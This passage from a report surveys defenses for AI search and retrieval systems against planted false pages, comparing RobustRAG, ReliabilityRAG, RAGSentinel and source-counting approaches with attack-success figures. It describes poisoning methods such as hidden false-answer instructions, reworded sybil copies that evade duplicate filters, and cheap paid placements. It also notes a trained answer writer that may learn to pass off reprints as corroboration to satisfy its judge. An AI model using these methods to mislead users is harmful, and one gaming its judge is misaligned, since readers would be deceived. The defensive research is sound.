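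The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the question, the model and the defense, and can place the false passages at any rank. However, it doesn't limit how many false passages the search step retrieves. It also doesn't help when pages published in good faith are wrong. For example, if nine newspapers reprint a mistaken AP story, the error gets nine votes.

These are the results for Llama 2 7B, a small open model, with one false passage among ten:

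| Method | RealtimeQA: correct, no attack | RealtimeQA: guaranteed correct | Natural Questions: correct, no attack | Natural Questions: guaranteed correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 61% | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| Keywords | 64% | 34% | 56% | 31% |
| Token by token | 61% | 31% | 53% | 36% |

Each figure comes from 100 questions, so the margin of error is about ten percentage points. The guaranteed figures describe the worst possible attack, and real attacks did less damage. When the researchers ran PoisonedRAG's attack on RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, the keyword method still answered 64% correctly. It cut the attack's success rate from 76% to 11%.

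The guarantee weakens as the number of false passages rises, and it disappears when five of the ten are false. RobustRAG also took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as the undefended system. It calls the model ten times, but each call reads only one passage, so the time doesn't rise tenfold.

The loss of accuracy was small for short answers but larger for longer text. When Llama 2 wrote short biographies, the keyword method lowered the average quality score from 71.8 to 62.2 out of 100. In one test, processing passages in groups of three removed a seven-point loss of accuracy, but a false passage can then spoil its whole group.

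### Keeping the passages that agree

Later defenses try to avoid these losses by choosing a trustworthy set of passages and letting the model read them together. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that also starts with one answer per passage. A second model then checks which answers contradict each other, and the system keeps the largest set with no contradictions. If two sets are equally large, it picks the one from higher-ranked pages.

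Shen and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini by hiding an instruction to give a false answer in the top-ranked of ten documents. Accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 66.6% to 31.2% without a defense, from 60.4% to 57.6% with RobustRAG, and from 66.0% to 59.6% with ReliabilityRAG. ReliabilityRAG also wrote biographies almost as well as the undefended system. Its formal guarantee covers attacks on up to a fifth of the documents and assumes that the second model seldom misjudges a contradiction. The preference for high-ranked pages helps defend against attackers who can reach only the bottom of the results, but it would help an attacker who publishes on a site the engine already ranks highly, as the Fudan team did.

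RAGSentinel, by Quan and colleagues, compares retrieved documents without generating an answer from each. A separate model reads the question alone and then with each document, and the system records how each document changes that model's internal representation. It subtracts the average change, which mostly reflects the shared topic, and finds a central point among the remaining differences. Documents whose differences lie far from that point are probably false if most of the others are accurate. The answering model receives at most half of the retrieved documents.

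The team compared these defenses on Mistral 7B, another small open model, with one PoisonedRAG document among ten:

| Defense | Natural Questions: correct, no attack | Attack success | HotpotQA: correct, no attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 40% | 73% | 60% |
| RobustRAG | 64% | 11% | 57% | 30% |
| RAGSentinel | 69% | 4% | 68% | 9% |

RobustRAG lost the most accuracy on HotpotQA, where answering a question may require a name from one page and a date from another. A system that reads one page at a time can't easily combine them. RAGSentinel took about one second per question, compared with three for RobustRAG and half a second with no defense. But how much accuracy it lost depended on the model. With Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy without an attack fell from 76% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 86% to 72% on MS-MARCO.

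RAGSentinel's guarantee requires honest documents to be in the majority and false ones to look clearly different from them. In practice, the majority had to be large. With four false documents out of ten, the system gave the attacker's answer more often than the correct one.

Most of these tests use very few false passages. Xiang and colleagues and Quan and colleagues mainly used one in ten, and the default in *PRA-RAG* (2026), which combines results from overlapping groups of passages, is equivalent to one in eight. *Consistency Is the Attack Surface* (Li, Guo and Xu, 2026) tested a harder case, with three differently worded false passages and five places to fill. At least one false passage took a place for 94% of questions, and all three did for 53%.

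When at least one false passage was present, RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG both gave the attacker's answer 51% of the time, only slightly less than the 58% with no defense. The rate was 23% with one false passage and 59% with all three. Both defenses also reduced accuracy from 33% to 22% when there was no attack.

The researchers' own defense, CoordGuard, does roughly the opposite of RAGSentinel. It removes a group of passages that closely match both one another and the question. This lowered the attack success rate to 17%, but it also removed legitimate passages that agreed with one another, and accuracy without an attack fell to 19%. A more cautious setting kept accuracy at 32% but let 33% of attacks succeed. To choose between RAGSentinel and CoordGuard, an operator would need to know whether the false pages were a minority or the main group, which is usually uncertain.

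Lu and Zhang (2026) found in *The Corroboration Illusion* that attackers can come close to making three out of five passages false, even in a large collection. They had small models forecast 500 real events using 17.4 million news articles, and added up to ten invented articles per event. When they added five, the main model kept ten articles or fewer, about four of them invented. A stricter relevance filter raised the proportion of invented articles because it removed genuine ones faster.

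Without a defense, one invented article moved 56% of the forecasts it could affect across the 50% line, and five moved 74%. Forecasting from each article separately and taking the median reduced these figures to 18% and 52%. About 12% of forecasts crossed the line by chance, so the defense almost eliminated the effect of one article but not of five. It also made forecasts more accurate without an attack, which suggests that processing articles separately doesn't always reduce accuracy.

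### Counting origins instead of passages

All of these defenses can treat copies as independent support. Suppose an engine retrieves ten passages, of which six are copies of one false report and four are independent and true. Counting each passage as one vote favors the false claim 6 to 4. If the engine recognizes the six copies and gives each original source one vote, the true claim wins 4 to 1.

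Counting this way can also reduce the support for a true claim. If the four true passages all came from one wire story, the vote would be 1 to 1, and the engine would have to compare the two origins. It might then find that one had been corrected. In the Przewodów case, both uncorrected pages depended on AP's first report, which AP withdrew.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024) describes a system that comes close to voting by origin. It produces one answer per source and gives more weight to answers from sources it estimates to be more reliable. A source can be as small as a single social media account. However, ten newspapers that ran the same wire story would still get ten votes unless somebody grouped them first. The system also needs more computation as the number of sources grows.

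False corroboration is common even in correct answers. In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) examined 256 answers from Tencent's Yuanbao that had passed an accuracy check. In 85 of them (33%), the sources cited for the main claim did not trace to at least two independent origins.

The team trained a small model to judge answers partly on whether they passed the independence test, then used its scores to train another model that writes answers. With the same retrieved pages, the share of answers that passed rose from 31% to 62%, according to a separate AI judge. Some of this gain may be false, because a model can learn to present reprints as corroboration if the judge doesn't detect it.

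Training can also make a model less sensitive to repetition. Schuster and colleagues reduced the effect of repeated text by up to 79% while preserving at least 72.5% of the models' original preferences between types of source. This would help with honest reprints, but it can't help a model determine whether two differently worded reports are independent.

Copy detection doesn't have to be perfect to change the vote. Suppose that the software has a fixed chance of recognizing each of the five extra copies of the false report, and counts every copy it misses as a new origin:

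| Chance of recognizing each copy | Falsehood wins | Tie | Truth wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 19% | 31% | 50% |
| 80% | 0.7% | 5% | 94% |

The table assumes that the software misses each copy independently, but an attacker can cause it to miss them all together. If the attacker rewrites all six reports and publishes them under different names, the software may count six origins, and the falsehood wins 6 to 4 again. Five apparent origins would be enough. Liu and colleagues paid $14 to place posts on five sites, though the posts appeared at nearly the same time, which would have been a clue that they shared an origin.

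Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, measured the effect of such rewriting. They gave a large open model ten passages, including six that supported a false answer and two that supported the correct one. The model gave the false answer to 4.0% of questions when the six were identical and 22.8% when they differed in wording. A filter based on word overlap caught all the identical groups and none of the reworded ones. A filter based on meaning caught 86% of the reworded groups and wrongly flagged 1.8% of honest pairs on the same topic.

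The identical copies still did harm, since the model answered only 16% of questions correctly when it received them. It mostly declined to answer or gave some third answer. An attacker who only wants to prevent a correct answer may therefore not need to reword the copies.

### Caps, several indexes and diverse rankings

A search engine could cap the number of pages it takes from one domain. Direct tests of such caps against planted pages are hard to find, but the Fudan experiments suggest how they would work. When the team put 20 articles about an invention on one portal, the extra copies seemed mostly to add links to the same answers. A cap of one page per domain would have removed most of those links, but not necessarily the claim. It would also have left only five of the 13 posts from the $14 purchase.

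Domains are also a poor guide to whether sources are independent. Under a per-domain cap, two Reddit users who have never met would share one place, while the Pravda network could fill many places with its 182 web addresses. A cap per owner would handle the Pravda sites better, but it requires knowing who owns each site, which French investigators had to trace in this case. Caps can also exclude useful pages. For example, someone applying for public housing may need several pages from the same city government.

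Drawing on several search indexes protects an engine if one of them fails, but its effect on false pages depends on how the engine combines the results. If a false page has a 20% chance of ranking highly in each of three independent indexes, an engine that accepts pages from any of them would retrieve it 49% of the time. An engine that uses one index would retrieve it 20% of the time. Requiring a page to rank highly in at least two indexes would lower the chance to 10%, but it would also exclude true pages that rank highly in only one. Real indexes are not fully independent, so the differences would probably be smaller.

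Tests of AI agents that do security work give some indirect support for wider searching. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026) found that retrieving from several sources greatly reduced how often agents adopted false claims when correct documents were also available, but helped much less when there were none. The experiments did not include an attacker who planted the same claim in many sources.

Ranking for diversity has a more awkward problem. A common method, maximal marginal relevance, chooses each new page by

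λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × similarity to the closest page already chosen

where λ sets the balance between relevance and variety. This pushes identical copies down the list. But suppose that λ is 0.5 and that several true articles have a relevance of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.9 to one another. After the engine has chosen one of them, the next true article scores 0. A false page with a relevance of 0.7 and a similarity of 0.5 scores 0.1, so it takes second place because it disagrees.

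Li and colleagues also argue that such methods don't necessarily remove a group of false pages that are each worded differently. Using more varied sources can also bring in weaker ones, even when no one is attacking the system. Gemini, for example, cited a wider range of sites, but it also cited Fandom and Grokipedia more.

### Approved and blocked publishers

An engine could instead accept only publishers on an approved list. Lu and Zhang tested a list of the 2,000 publishers with the most articles in their collection. It reduced the effect of five invented articles from unknown publishers to the level of chance and barely changed accuracy when there was no attack. When the researchers labeled the same articles with the names of approved publishers, the attack worked as well as it had without the list. Changing a label in a database is easier than publishing on the real Reuters website,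 so a live engine that checks the domain would be harder to fool, unless an approved site lets anyone post.

Blocking sites that let anyone post is a milder version of the same idea. Zhang and colleagues tried it on Co-STORM, a research agent that took about 17% of its sources from such sites. Across 176 questions, the average quality score of its reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26, and the variety of its sources fell slightly. The researchers caution that neither measure depends much on which sources an agent uses. Blocking these sites also removes expertise, such as a patient's account of living with a rare illness or a programmer's fix for an obscure bug, and it doesn't stop an attacker who breaks into an ordinary website.

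*Poisoned Playbooks* describes restricting security agents to trusted sources as often the strongest practical defense, though one that removes some of the outside knowledge that makes the agents useful. For news, an approved list would also deepen the dependence on a few publishers. Reuters and AP would surely be on any such list, so the list would not have stopped the false missile report or the false tariff headline.

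Approved publishers can also disagree. Li, Padman and Krishnan (2026), in *Same Question, Different Source, Different Answer*, tested questions from transplant patients against handbooks from several medical institutions. They found that an answer could change depending on which handbook the system retrieved. Approving only one institution would make the answers consistent but hide the disagreement from patients.

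### When there is only one origin

An engine could omit a claim if every page that supports it traces back to one origin. That rule would have stopped the false claims about bixonimania, the hot-dog championship and the president's death from rabies, provided the engine could trace the copies.

The rule would also withhold many correct answers. In Zhao and colleagues' sample of 256 answers, all of which had passed the accuracy check, 89 cited fewer than two independent origins for the main claim, and another 23 had no valid citation. An engine that required two independent origins among its citations would have withheld at least those 89 answers (35%), unless it found a second origin among the pages it had retrieved but not cited.

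Some claims have only one proper source. Articles about a court ruling all depend on the ruling, so the ruling itself is the best citation. In 2008, the bankruptcy court's records would have been better evidence about United Airlines than any number of headlines. A witness's first report of an accident may also be true before anyone else can confirm it. An engine could accept a single source when that source is responsible for the fact, and require a second, independent one when a blog reports a medical discovery. This would involve assessing who is in a position to know, which is harder than counting sources.

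An operator probably can't rely on the model to decline to answer when sources conflict. Schuster and colleagues gave models two conflicting tables and the option "Can't be answered". Most models usually chose one of the tables, although they had too little information to do so. The three OLMo 2 models gave the option an average probability of 1.3% or less. Qwen2.5 32B gave it 59%, but this fell to 46% when the tables showed their sources.

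An engine could also answer and tell the user how many origins support the claim. Part of the technology exists, since the judging model that Zhao and colleagues trained can list the origins it finds. The benefit is uncertain because the defense studies above don't test how readers respond to such a label. If the count were wrong, a label reading "five independent sources" would make a well-disguised planted claim more convincing than five ordinary links would.

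Naming the origin would be more useful than giving only the number of origins. A Supreme Court judgment and an anonymous post from last week would each count as one origin, but a reader who saw the name would know which to trust.
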